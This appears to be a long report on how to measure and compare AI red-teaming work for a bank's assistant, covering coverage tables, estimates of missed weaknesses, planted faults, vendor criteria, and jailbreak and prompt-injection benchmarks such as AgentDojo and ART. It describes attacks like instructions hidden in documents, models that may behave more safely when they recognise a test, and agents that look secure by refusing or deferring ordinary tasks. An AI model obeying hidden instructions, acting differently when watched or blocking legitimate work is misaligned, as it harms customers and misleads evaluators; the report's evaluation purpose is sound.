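| Risk | System part | Attack class | Language and user | Work done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of a stranger's balance | Model and filters | Long conversation | English, ordinary customer | 40 goals, 50 attempts each, 30 hours | 6 goals achieved |
| Leak of a stranger's balance | Account database | Requests sent straight to the database tool | English, ordinary customer | 12 goals, 5 hours | None achieved |
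| False promise about interest | Model and filters | Single message | Polish, ordinary customer | 5 goals, 1 attempt each, 20 minutes | None achieved |
| Unauthorised payment | Account tools | Instructions hidden in a document | English, outside fraudster | Untested: no access to uploads | Unknown |

### Why a filled cell can mislead

If the table had only ticks and blanks, the first three rows would look the same. Five Polish messages sent in 20 minutes, which is hardly a test, would get the same tick as 30 hours of work in English.

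Some published coverage scores have this weakness. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories its automated attacker activated. One success in each category would earn the same full score as a hundred in each. The score is not enough by itself, and the paper reports it with five other measures, including how new the findings are and whether they recur.

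Large numbers within a cell can also mislead, because testers often return to weaknesses they already know. *STAR* (2024) warns that open-ended instructions and rewards for easily identified harms can encourage this. A cell with 40 goals may then contain only one idea, worded 40 ways. Someone outside the testing team could group the goals by approach and add the number of groups to the table.

OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to set minimum coverage before they start, including the depth of testing and the number of test items, and to report untested categories as findings. It also recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because a model that resists a single-message attack may still fail in a long conversation. These rules would at least stop a vendor from redefining coverage to fit the tests it ran.

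A table can list only the weaknesses that someone has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs. The bank needs a second source of information to estimate how many the red team missed.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If half the second batch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the method's use in ordinary software security, under the name Lincoln index. One team reviews the code and leaves the faults it finds in place, then a second team reviews it and the company counts how many of the same faults that team finds.

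Suppose two teams test the same version of the bank's assistant without talking to each other. The first finds 30 weaknesses and the second finds 24, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 24, or half, so its 30 are probably about half of the total:

estimated total = (30 × 24) / 12 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different weaknesses, which leaves an estimated 18 that both missed.

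With an overlap of only 12, the estimate is rough. A common approximate 95% interval for the number missed runs from 7 to 42. The result also depends on which findings count as the same weakness. A stricter reviewer who accepted only 9 matches would raise the estimated total to 80, with 35 missed, while a more lenient one who accepted 15 would lower it to 48, with 9 missed. One workable rule is that two findings match if one repair would fix both. The reviewer should apply this rule before anyone calculates the total.

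A more serious problem is that some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. Both teams will find most of the easy ones, and the large overlap will make it look as though few weaknesses remain to be found. The following example has 120 weaknesses, and the figures are averages over many repetitions.

| Weaknesses | Present | Found by first team | Found by second team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
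| Easy | 20 | 15 | 14 | 10.5 |
| Hard | 100 | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| All | 120 | 30 | 24 | 12 |

The bank would see the same 30, 24 and 12 as before and estimate 18 missed weaknesses, when the teams had missed 78. The estimate will also be too low if the teams use the same software or learned from the same published attacks, because they will miss the same weaknesses. It can be too high if the bank sends the teams to different parts of the system, since they then have little chance to find the same weaknesses. In most red teaming an underestimate is more likely, so the bank should treat 18 as a minimum.

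A bank with one vendor can do something similar with separate testing sessions. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, estimates the total by adding Q₁²/(2Q₂) to the number already found. Q₁ is the number of weaknesses that appeared in exactly one session and Q₂ the number that appeared in exactly two. If 42 weaknesses turned up over many sessions, 20 in only one session and 8 in two, the estimate is 42 + 400/16, or 67. This is also a lower bound unless the rarest weaknesses are about equally hard to find.

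Capture-recapture comes from ecology and software security, and there appears to be no published use of it in AI red teaming. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to AI testing, estimating the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before. It builds on the Good-Turing estimator of 1953, which in its simplest form divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 2,000 trial sessions with the bank's assistant produced six kinds of failure that occurred only once, the estimate would be 6/2,000, or 0.3%.

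A developer who checks that figure after every session and stops at the first low value will sometimes stop when the value is low only by chance. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding agents, their limit was tighter than the one from a standard Good-Turing calculation corrected for repeated checks.

The method needs sessions that represent expected use or differ from it in a known way. The bank can use it to estimate how often ordinary customers will meet a new kind of failure. The 0.3% would be little help in predicting what a fraudster finds, because he does not pick requests at random.

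### Testing the testers with planted faults

The bank could also put faults into the assistant itself and count how many the vendor finds. It might give one type of account the wrong permissions, switch off a filter in one language, or place a false interest rate in a document the assistant consults. It would do this on a test copy with invented customers, and someone outside the vendor's team would keep the list of faults.

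If the vendor finds 14 of 20 planted faults, its detection rate is 70%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the test can distinguish a good team from a very poor one, but not from a fairly good one. Narrowing the interval to about ten points either side would take about 80 faults, which is a lot to plant in one assistant.

The rate also gives another estimate of how many weaknesses remain. If the same vendor found 42 real weaknesses and real ones are as easy to find as planted ones, the total is 42/0.70, or 60. Across the interval for the rate, the total ranges from 49 to 87. Planted faults are probably easier to find, since their creators tend to choose clean examples of problems they already understand. The bank should vary their difficulty and report the rate for each level. It should also count false alarms, because a vendor that reports everything as a fault would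 get credit for all 20.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* describes planting faults in conventional software as a way to assess security testers. AI researchers have similarly trained hidden faults into models and asked teams to find them. The bank would use the idea to compare commercial vendors. Laboratories in other fields use a formal version called proficiency testing, which is relevant to how a standards body could set a measure.

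A simpler approach is to give every tester the same system with known weaknesses. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) did this with AI models as the testers, over 400 runs. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs and Claude in 61%. But overloaded servers cut some of Claude's runs short, and the testing software did not retry them. The gap therefore reflects both the models' skill and the server capacity of Claude's provider.

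The study recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, which is enough to detect only a large difference, such as 50% versus 86%. Human vendors will rarely repeat an exercise 30 times, and they would remember the answers if they did. A bank that wants to compare two vendors fairly therefore needs an exercise with many different faults.

### CSET's two proposals

Testing guarded and unguarded versions side by side is the more useful of CSET's two proposals. Suppose the vendor tries 200 goals and the assistant misbehaves on 120 of them with its safeguards off. With the safeguards on, it misbehaves on 6 of those 120 and on none of the others. The overall success rate is 3%, but 80 of the goals don't test the safeguards, because the assistant didn't misbehave on them even with the safeguards off. The safeguards failed on 5% of the remaining 120.

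This comparison checks whether the goals were worth trying. It shows much less about the testers' skill, because an unguarded model may comply with a plain request. To measure skill, the bank could add a third version with an old filter that specialists already know how to beat. A vendor that cannot beat the old filter has not tested the new one rigorously.

Access is the main obstacle. The bank can turn off its own filters but usually cannot remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. The developer may have a version without them, but it will have good reasons not to lend it.

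CSET thinks its other proposal, edit distance, could help researchers sort successful prompts and see which features defeat a safeguard. But edit distance is a poor guide to an attacker's effort, and it is hard to interpret. Changing "What is my balance?" to "What is her balance?" takes one edit if the tester counts words and three if she counts characters. Both numbers are small, even though the question is now about someone else's balance. Testers also report only the prompts they happened to find, so they may have missed a smaller change that would have worked too.

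A narrower use, testing a repair, makes more sense. The vendor can start from an attack that the assistant now blocks and look for the smallest change that makes it work again. If changing two words is enough, the developer has probably blocked a phrase and left the weakness in place. Failing to find a small change is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the vendor may not have looked hard enough.

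### OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor

Most buyers will never plant a fault or hire two teams, and they have to choose a vendor from a sales presentation. In February 2026, OWASP published a guide for them, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*. It covers simple systems, such as chatbots, and advanced ones, such as agents that use tools or work with other agents.

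Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* lists the guide's signs of strong and weak vendors. Strong vendors can reproduce their tests over long conversations, design attacks for the customer's system and produce new findings. Their reports connect each technical failure to its effect on the business, and people verify the serious failures. Weak vendors pass off stock collections of jailbreaks as their own work, promise one-click testing or complete coverage, or examine only a model's text when the model can also take actions.

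The guide also lists metrics to demand:

- for simple systems, the jailbreak success rate, how often attacks get past the safeguards, how often the system invents facts, and how serious any leaks are;
- for systems that look up documents, how reliable the retrieval stays under attack;
- for agents, how often tools misfire, how often the agent makes unsafe tool calls, and how often one agent's failure spreads to others.

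It warns buyers against scores without an explanation of how the vendor calculated severity or how anyone could reproduce the result. It also says vendors should keep logs that let someone replay an attack step by step, and should state specifically how long they keep a customer's data and who else receives it.

These are sensible questions, and the warning about complete coverage could by itself save a buyer money. But a list of metric names does not make two answers comparable, since both of the bank's vendors could call their percentages a jailbreak success rate.

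Staff at the German testing firm usd reviewed the guide in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026). They found it solid but thought it gave too much prominence to automated tools and neglected the websites, programs and permissions around the AI. They also objected to the split between simple and advanced systems, since a "simple" chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger real actions. The bank's assistant is a good example. The firm sells expert-led tests of whole systems, so its criticisms favour its own services, but its objection to the split is still valid.

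### Repairs and retests

A vendor can cover a system thoroughly but deliver findings that the bank's developers can't reproduce, and they need to reproduce a fault before they can fix it. OWASP AI Exchange asks for the steps that reproduce each finding and how often they work. For example, a leak that recurs in 6 of 20 fresh attempts has an observed reproduction rate of 30%. The bank can also calculate the share of all findings that its own staff reproduced, which is a fair measure of how well the vendor wrote them up.

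The lower an attack's reproduction rate, the more attempts the retest needs. If an attack worked 30% of the time and the repair did nothing, the chance that 20 independent attempts would all fail is less than 0.1%, so 20 failures are strong evidence that the repair had an effect. If the attack worked only 5% of the time, that chance is 36%, and the vendor would need 59 failures in a row to bring it below 5%.

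The vendor should retest the original prompt and also try new wordings of the same attack. The bank should check that ordinary customers still get answers, since an assistant that refuses everything will pass any security retest. The report should list each result separately.

The success rate on retest also needs a clear denominator. If the bank attempted repairs for 35 of 42 findings and 28 passed, it can report 80% of attempted repairs or 67% of all findings. The second figure is harder to improve by skipping difficult faults, but it counts as failures any risks the bank knowingly accepted, unless the report lists them separately.

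The bank should measure repair time from the vendor's report to a successful retest. As with testers' times to a first success, it should report the median for all findings, including those still open. A repair is usually slow because of the bank's staffing or because the fault is hard to fix. Slow repair counts against the vendor only when developers lost time trying to understand or reproduce the finding.

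### NIST's proof about lasting guarantees

Even when a repair performs well on retest, the bank may want to know whether it can ever stop looking for weaknesses. On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that, in its words, "a fixed set of guardrails placed on AI is not universally robust". Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published his proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026).

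The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The version of the paper that Vassilev released in December 2025 models the guardrails as a "checker", a procedure that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. The first theorem is that for every such checker, there is a true statement it can never verify.

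To find one, Vassilev picks a large number n and a prompt x that the policy blocks, and considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

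Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some prompt. A program could then search all pairs of blocked prompts and possible proofs, stop at the first pair the checker accepted, and output that prompt. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down (20 bits for a million). For large n the program is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the verified statement that no program that short can output the prompt. The checker can therefore never verify the statement for large n.

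The first theorem assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. A second covers real systems, which accept very long but finite prompts, and assumes that they have every program able to output a string of that length. The second argument is weaker because, in one of its two cases, short programs can output all the blocked prompts. The statement being checked is then false, so a checker that fails to verify it has not missed anything.

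Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy goes further than the theorem supports. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs, and the policy already blocks the prompt it mentions. An assistant that refused every message would satisfy the theorem and still be impossible to jailbreak. The conclusion also depends on the premise that a useful system has to answer some requests whose intent it cannot reliably judge. Vassilev makes a good informal case for this premise from the ambiguity of human language, but the proof does not establish it.

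The proof also doesn't show how to find a successful attack, how common such attacks are, or how much effort it takes to find one. It also doesn't mean that prompts can cause every kind of harm. If the database correctly limits the bank's assistant to the logged-in customer's records, no prompt will make the assistant reveal another customer's real balance.

Vassilev's practical advice is well supported even without the mathematics, since competitors in the Gray Swan contest beat all 13 models they faced. He recommends red teaming constantly, updating the safeguards regularly and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. His goal is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. The bank could track its progress towards this goal by recording how many expert hours it takes to find each new weakness, provided it keeps hiring testers of similar skill.

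## Choosing a public test set

Skilled testers are expensive, so the bank's security manager may ask whether a public benchmark could replace some of their work. Many benchmarks are free to download, and developers may have published results for the models she is considering. Before relying on those results, she needs to know what the benchmark contains and how closely its contents resemble the attacks her assistant will face.

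### What a benchmark contains

A complete red-teaming benchmark has attack goals, attacks, a judge, and a rule for turning verdicts into a score. Some well-known sets supply only some of these. AdvBench, for example, is a list of 520 harmful requests, so two teams that report results on it may have used different attacks and judges.

AgentDojo, the framework behind CAISI's hijacking evaluation, is more complete. It pairs user tasks with malicious tasks and, for each pair, hides the attacker's instructions in an email or file, where outside text would normally appear. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that fixed functions then check the state of the simulated system, such as whether money moved, so no judge has to interpret the agent's reply.

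*SecOPD* (2026) sets out the three rates that the scoring rule produces: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share of user tasks it completes under attack, and the share of malicious tasks it completes. The last two can both be high, because an agent can pay the customer's bill and also send money to a fraudster in the same session.

Researchers use AgentDojo in different ways. *SecOPD* ran one fixed attack on all 949 task pairs. *Render Before Reading* (2026) selected 130 pairs and tried seven attack templates on each, for 910 trials. *SecPO* (2026) ran its fixed attack on every task but its adaptive attacks on only 80 pairs, none in the banking setting. All three used version 1.2.1, and two used a defence that repeats the user's request to the agent. A rate on AgentDojo therefore means little without details of the attack, task pairs and defences.

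### Benchmarks and attack generators

Of the 23 tools and resources in CSET's survey, 18 could run tests against a target system. The other five only helped testers, for example by writing prompts. CSET places the 18 on a range from benchmark-style tools to evaluation harnesses. A benchmark-style tool, such as NVIDIA's Garak, sends a ready-made set of prompts built around one threat model. A harness, such as UK AISI's Inspect, runs the tests, but the team must supply the test data and write any custom code.

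An attack generator writes new attacks during the test, often by using one AI model to attack another, as PyRIT can. Two companies that run the same generator will probably test their systems with different attacks, which makes their results harder to compare. But a generator can find weaknesses that a fixed list misses. Someone has to add new attacks to a benchmark, and CSET found that many tools have no active developer.

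More than half of the tools used AI judges, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the scores were. None had built-in support for human scoring. A company that downloads one of these tools still has to check for itself how reliable the judge is.

*AutoDojo* combines the two approaches by keeping the tasks from existing benchmarks and generating new attacks for them. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the generated attacks succeeded against it. Progent, a defence that restricts which tools an agent can use, resisted both kinds of attack. A buyer who tested the two defences with only the fixed attacks would have had no reason to prefer Progent.

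### The main sets

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, contain harmful requests to a chatbot and use AI models to judge the replies. HarmBench sorts its requests into seven subject categories. *TwinBreak* (2025) gives HarmBench's size as 200 prompts and *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) gives it as 510, presumably because they count different parts of the set. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one on a similar topic. The harmless requests show whether a model refuses merely because a request contains a word such as "kill".

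Researchers still use these older sets. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses HarmBench. But neither set tests what an agent does with its tools, so neither can show whether an assistant will move money for a fraudster.

Gray Swan built its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from a public competition in spring 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and the organisers kept up to five strong attacks for each combination of scenario and model. Because the benchmark contains only attacks that have already worked, it will produce high attack success rates. It tests whether a system resists proven attacks, but it cannot measure how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

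Gray Swan's 2026 competition produced a newer set of 2,679 attacks, which Dziemian and colleagues reran on every model. They published the test software but withheld most of the attacks. The 95 they released had worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models in the competition. If the bank's assistant runs on one of those closed models, the public attacks will almost certainly have a success rate near zero. The bank would have to ask Gray Swan to run the full set.

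The largest recent set is DTap-Bench, which took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours to build, according to *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Some of the people behind it work for Virtue AI, a security vendor. Its tasks cover attacks by the user and attacks hidden in outside material. Two of the agent frameworks tested often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request, so a judge reading only the final reply could count the run as safe. Agents were less vulnerable in finance settings than in email and messaging, so an average over all settings could mislead a bank.

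*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on longer tasks in which the agent has to change its plan. The table compares the five agent sets.

| Set | Contents | Judge | Use and recent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (2024) | 949 task pairs in four settings, including banking | Program checks of the simulated system | Still in use in October 2026; some defences score near zero |
| ART (2025) | 4,700 proven attacks in 44 scenarios | AI judge; people heard appeals during the competition | Private leaderboard planned; most models failed nearly every scenario within 100 attempts |
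| Gray Swan's 2026 set | 2,679 proven attacks in 41 scenarios | Program check of the action and AI judge of the reply in 32 scenarios; one of the two in the rest | Most attacks private; quarterly competitions planned |
| AgentDyn (2026) | 560 task pairs in shopping, software and daily life | Framework similar to AgentDojo's | Public; nearly every defence let attacks through or blocked useful work |
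| DTap-Bench (2026) | 3,876 attack tasks, plus ordinary ones, in 14 fields | Program checks of the simulated system | Public; even the strongest agent, Claude Code, failed about a quarter of the time |

### Harmless items and duplicates

A benchmark can produce alarming compliance rates because its "harmful" requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 public prompts they had used to test repetition, ten for each of 16 kinds of behaviour that major AI companies' policies restrict. Models had complied with 31% to 52% of the undisguised requests overall, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. These rates suggested that either the models were very unsafe or the prompts were flawed.

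One prompt in the adult content category asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model can answer without violating any reasonable reading of the policies. The researchers also compared the ten prompts on political activities with OpenAI's policy. Complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and clearly not violate it for two. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could or would do something, such as help build a lobbying system, without asking it to do so. The study that introduced the set had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but even an attack that worked on all ten prompts would produce only one clear violation.

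Duplicates are easier to detect, because a program can compare every item with every other. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of school maths problems of the same size. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, at 16% with the looser threshold.

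Duplicate goals give one request too much weight. If 100 of 200 goals are versions of a single request that the model always refuses, and the model complies with 20 of the other 100, the reported attack success rate is 10%. Counting the repeated request once raises the rate to about 20%.

Golchin and Wetter also found that AdvBench's requests relied on openly criminal wording that a real attacker would avoid. On average, ten models complied with 3.86% of the original requests and 87.54% of versions without that wording. The size of the increase is uncertain because the researchers work for Labelbox, a data company, and because an AI model rewrote the requests and may have made some less harmful. Still, a low compliance rate on the original wording is poor evidence that a model would refuse a careful criminal.

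### Training on the test

A developer can train a model on a public test set, deliberately or by accident. Developers collect public material on a huge scale. *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes starting with over a million maths and science tasks from open collections, vendors and the developer's own software. Those tasks were not attacks, but a developer could collect public attack sets in the same way. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked widely shared versions.

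A model that does much better on the public items than on new ones of the same kind may have been trained on the public items. Suppose attacks succeed on 4 of 200 public goals and 24 of 200 new ones. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 15. The new goals might just be easier to achieve, so the vendor should also test a model trained before the benchmark came out. If that model shows no gap, training on the test becomes a more likely explanation.

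An agent with web access can also find a test online while taking it. When Beam's developers trained it to search the web, they blocked pages that contained both the questions and the answers. A tester should check the agent's browsing record for the benchmark's pages.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every system gets the same score. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each model. They looked for combinations that worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons. They found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test identifies the two weak models, but it cannot rank the two strong ones, because neither had any such combinations, or show that either is secure.

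Scores can also bunch together at the top. On ART, most models failed in nearly every scenario after ten attacks, but a single attack succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios. The bank could still use ART to compare models on a single attack. If every system scored zero on a test, the bank would need stronger attacks.

### Language, culture and fit

A test written in one country may define harm wrongly for another. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of applying an American definition of toxic speech to a British system. Translation does not solve this, because a request for someone's US Social Security number is still about an American document when it is written in Polish. Reading a sample of items will usually reveal the problem. If the assistant fails more often on goals that Polish speakers wrote than on translated ones, the translated set is too narrow.

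The tasks can also be a poor match for the product. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks required an agent to change its plan after reading something new. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent stick to its first plan and ignore all outside instructions, but a real agent has to follow some of them, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL, a defence with a near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo, stopped agents from completing much of their legitimate work on AgentDyn.

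In *AutoDojo*, attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document required than when the user named the action. If the bank's customers often make vague requests such as "please deal with this letter", a benchmark of precise requests will understate the risk.

A cautious agent can look secure because it does nothing. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo under its default instructions. In the records, it often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. For later tests, the researchers told it that it had enough information to act. The share of ordinary tasks an agent completes can reveal this problem, so the bank should always ask for it alongside the attack success rate.

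### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave more carefully when it recognises a test. Invented company names, a nearly empty mailbox or a famous benchmark question could all reveal that it is being tested. It is uncertain how much this affects the sets in the table. Golchin and Wetter's results are not evidence of this effect, because a model can refuse a request because of its criminal wording without recognising a test.

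The bank could run the same attack goals in the public simulation and in a realistic copy of its own system, with believable customers and a normal amount of data. A higher attack success rate in the realistic copy could mean that the model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, although differences in the tools could also cause it. If the developer provides the model's written reasoning, testers can search it for remarks about being tested. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, because it may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

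### From a fixed set to similar questions

A score on a benchmark's own questions may not hold for similar questions in general. Keller and colleagues, whose February 2026 publication is numbered NIST AI 800-3, define the two kinds of accuracy mathematically. Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability p_i, and the benchmark has n questions. Then:

benchmark accuracy = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n

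Generalized accuracy is the average of p over the whole population of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the interval for generalized accuracy also has to account for which questions were chosen.

Keller and colleagues also show what a generalized linear mixed model adds. A simple version is:

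log(p / (1 − p)) = the AI model's ability + the question's ease

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The statistical model treats the questions' ease as random draws from a wider distribution and estimates its spread. Because the model combines results from many questions and AI models, it can often give a narrower interval for generalized accuracy than simple averaging. But it requires more assumptions, and the evaluator can check only some of them against the data.

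This analysis can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. AI models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. Compared with the logic problems, their results on the table problems were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more from one question to another. A red team could use the same analysis to see whether an assistant fails consistently on a few goals or unpredictably on many.

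NIST's data came from 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, none of which contained attacks. Benchmark questions do not change in response to a model's answers, whereas an attacker can drop what fails and refine what works. Public attack sets are also not random samples of all possible attacks. A mixed model cannot correct for either problem.

AgentDyn's 560 pairs reuse 60 user tasks and only 28 malicious ones, so they do not give 560 independent results. A mixed model with separate terms for user tasks and malicious tasks could estimate how much each affects attack success, provided that some attacks succeed.

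### Selecting tests for the bank's assistant

The manager should start with the threat model and look for a test set with a similar attacker, system and harm. If the attacker is a fraudster who hides instructions in a document, AgentDojo's 144 banking pairs are a quick first test, and the finance tasks in DTap-Bench are a more demanding one. CSET's questions for choosing a tool add practical checks, such as whether anyone still maintains the tool and whether it sends private data to an outside service.

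She should then have two people read 50 randomly chosen items and compare them with the bank's own rules. If they judge 10 to be harmless, the harmless share of the whole set is probably between 11% and 33%, which is high enough to justify checking every item. The bank should remove harmless items and group duplicates before testing starts, so that nobody can improve the score by choosing which results to drop.

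Next, the vendor should run the ordinary tasks without attacks, then the harmful requests in plain form. This will show whether the agent can do the work and how much the attacks add.

These public sets simulate their own payment services and mailboxes, so they test a model and its general defences. They do not include the bank's database permissions, interest rates or Polish-speaking customers.

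| The bank's question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Which candidate model best resists known hidden instructions? | A public agent set |
| Has an update brought back an old weakness? | A public set, plus attacks from the bank's earlier reports |
| Can one customer see another's balance? | The bank's own cases, on a copy of its system with invented customers |
| Does the assistant promise rates that the bank does not offer? | The bank's own cases, based on real questions and current rates |
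| Do the safeguards work in Polish? | New cases by Polish speakers who know the bank's products |
| Can a persistent fraudster find a new attack? | Adaptive testers |

The bank can write its own cases in matched pairs, as JailbreakBench does. For every request to move money from a neighbour's account, it could include one to move the same amount between the customer's own accounts, which the assistant should carry out. The bank should also save some cases for retests and keep them secret from the people who repair the assistant.

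## Whether authoritative reference datasets bring firms into line

The bank's own test cases suit its assistant, but other firms cannot compare their results with the bank's. A reference dataset, which is a documented test set kept by a recognised body, could solve this problem because different parties can measure against it.

Giving the bank's two vendors the same attack goals would not have been enough to make their results comparable, because Vendor A made one attempt at each goal and Vendor B made up to 50. The standards body would also have to fix the number of attempts, the judge and the attackers' resources, so a useful reference dataset has to come with rules for running the test.

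### What would make a dataset authoritative

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. As of March 2024, evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them, and no mechanism ensured that all major models were tested on the same benchmarks.

An authoritative dataset needs a maintainer that both buyers and developers recognise, preferably one with no stake in the results. NIST is a public body that sells no AI models. MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks, works with many AI developers. Those developers know a lot about current attacks, but MLCommons needs rules that stop them from influencing their own grades.

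The keeper of a reference dataset should document who wrote each item, in which language and for which threat model. Experts should check the labels, including whether each request labelled "harmful" breaks the stated rules. The keeper should issue a new version whenever an item changes, and anyone publishing results should name the version they used. The keeper also needs the money and staff to replace items as attacks change.

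Firms need a way to appeal against errors, which is awkward when the items are secret. Suppose a developer suspects that ten hidden items are harmless. The keeper would have to replace any items it showed the developer. Losing ten hardly affects a set of 12,000 but removes 5% of a set of 200. The keeper could instead ask an outside reviewer to rule on the items in confidence. If the appeal succeeds, the keeper should recalculate every firm's score, since the faulty items affected them all.

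### Open and secret test data

Open data lets outsiders check the maintainer's work. Researchers could find the duplicates in AdvBench because they could read the dataset. But developers can also train on open data, which is the main argument for a sequestered test set, one that the maintainer hides from the firms whose systems are being tested.

An organization that maintains a reference dataset can use both public and private prompts. For each language in its AILuminate safety benchmark, MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Developers get no advance access to the private prompts or to the model that judges the replies, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025).

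This arrangement partly answers the objection that firms will train to the test. Suppose a developer trains its model on the practice prompts, and the share of unsafe replies to them falls from 15% to 5%. If the share also falls to about 5% on the private prompts, the model has learned something general about requests of this kind. If it stays near 15%, the model has mostly memorised the practice set.

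Testing can expose a dataset's private prompts, because a developer can record any that are sent to a model on its servers. The dataset's keeper can forbid this by contract or run the model on its own machines, but a company with a valuable closed model may refuse to hand it over. Regularly replacing the prompts limits the damage from a leak in either case.

### What buyers would gain and what could go wrong

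With a common reference dataset, a percentage in a sales presentation would have a fixed meaning. If two vendors reported a rate for version 3 of the dataset, with ten attempts per goal and the official judge, the bank would not need an expert to work out why their figures differed.

Buyers could also share costs. If ten banks are each considering the same five models, they might commission 50 separate tests, which would cost $1.25 million at Forrester's estimate of $25,000 for basic automated testing. Testing each model once and publishing the results would cost $125,000. Each bank would still have to test its own application, but it could start from a shorter list of models.

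A shared reference dataset allows comparison over time only while its attacks resemble the ones that attackers use. Developers block known attacks and attackers find new ones, so the dataset's maintainer has to replace old attacks. This makes this year's score hard to compare with last year's, unless the maintainer runs both versions of the dataset on an unchanged system.

Suppose last year's assistant failed on 4% of version 1 of a reference dataset and fails on 10% of version 2, while this year's assistant fails on 6% of version 2. The new assistant is better against the new attacks, even though its 6% looks worse than last year's published 4%. To discover this, the dataset's keeper needs a frozen copy of the old assistant to test on version 2. An openly released model is convenient for this because its developer cannot withdraw it.

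Poor fit with local systems is harder to solve. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a public benchmark released in July 2026 and drawn from more than 42,000 attempts by 320 participants. More than half of its tests are in Swahili or Hausa. An international body would struggle to write such material itself, and a bank with only English and Polish customers would have no use for it. A keeper could maintain a small common core and let national or industry groups add their own parts, with a separate score for each part.

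NSS Labs (2026), a commercial tester of security products, goes further in fitting tests to the product. Its method for testing AI protection products matches each test to the features that the vendor publicly documents, and it does not fully disclose the test cases to vendors in advance. Matching tests to features should make each result more relevant to the product. But products with different features may take different tests, so buyers can't compare their results as easily as they could with a common set.

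The most serious objection to a reference dataset is that it can give false assurance. A sales team can turn a good score on 200 goals into a claim that the product is safe. The dataset's keeper can publish the failure rate and its uncertainty interval beside any grade, list what the test left out, and give each result an expiry date. Buyers can use the scores to rule out models that did badly, then test the remaining ones in their own applications. These measures reduce the problem, but some buyers will still look only at the grade.

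### Face recognition and code scanning

NIST has run tests of this kind in other fields for long enough for any effects on firms to show. It has tested commercial face recognition software since 2000. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have not seen and publishes each product's error rates.

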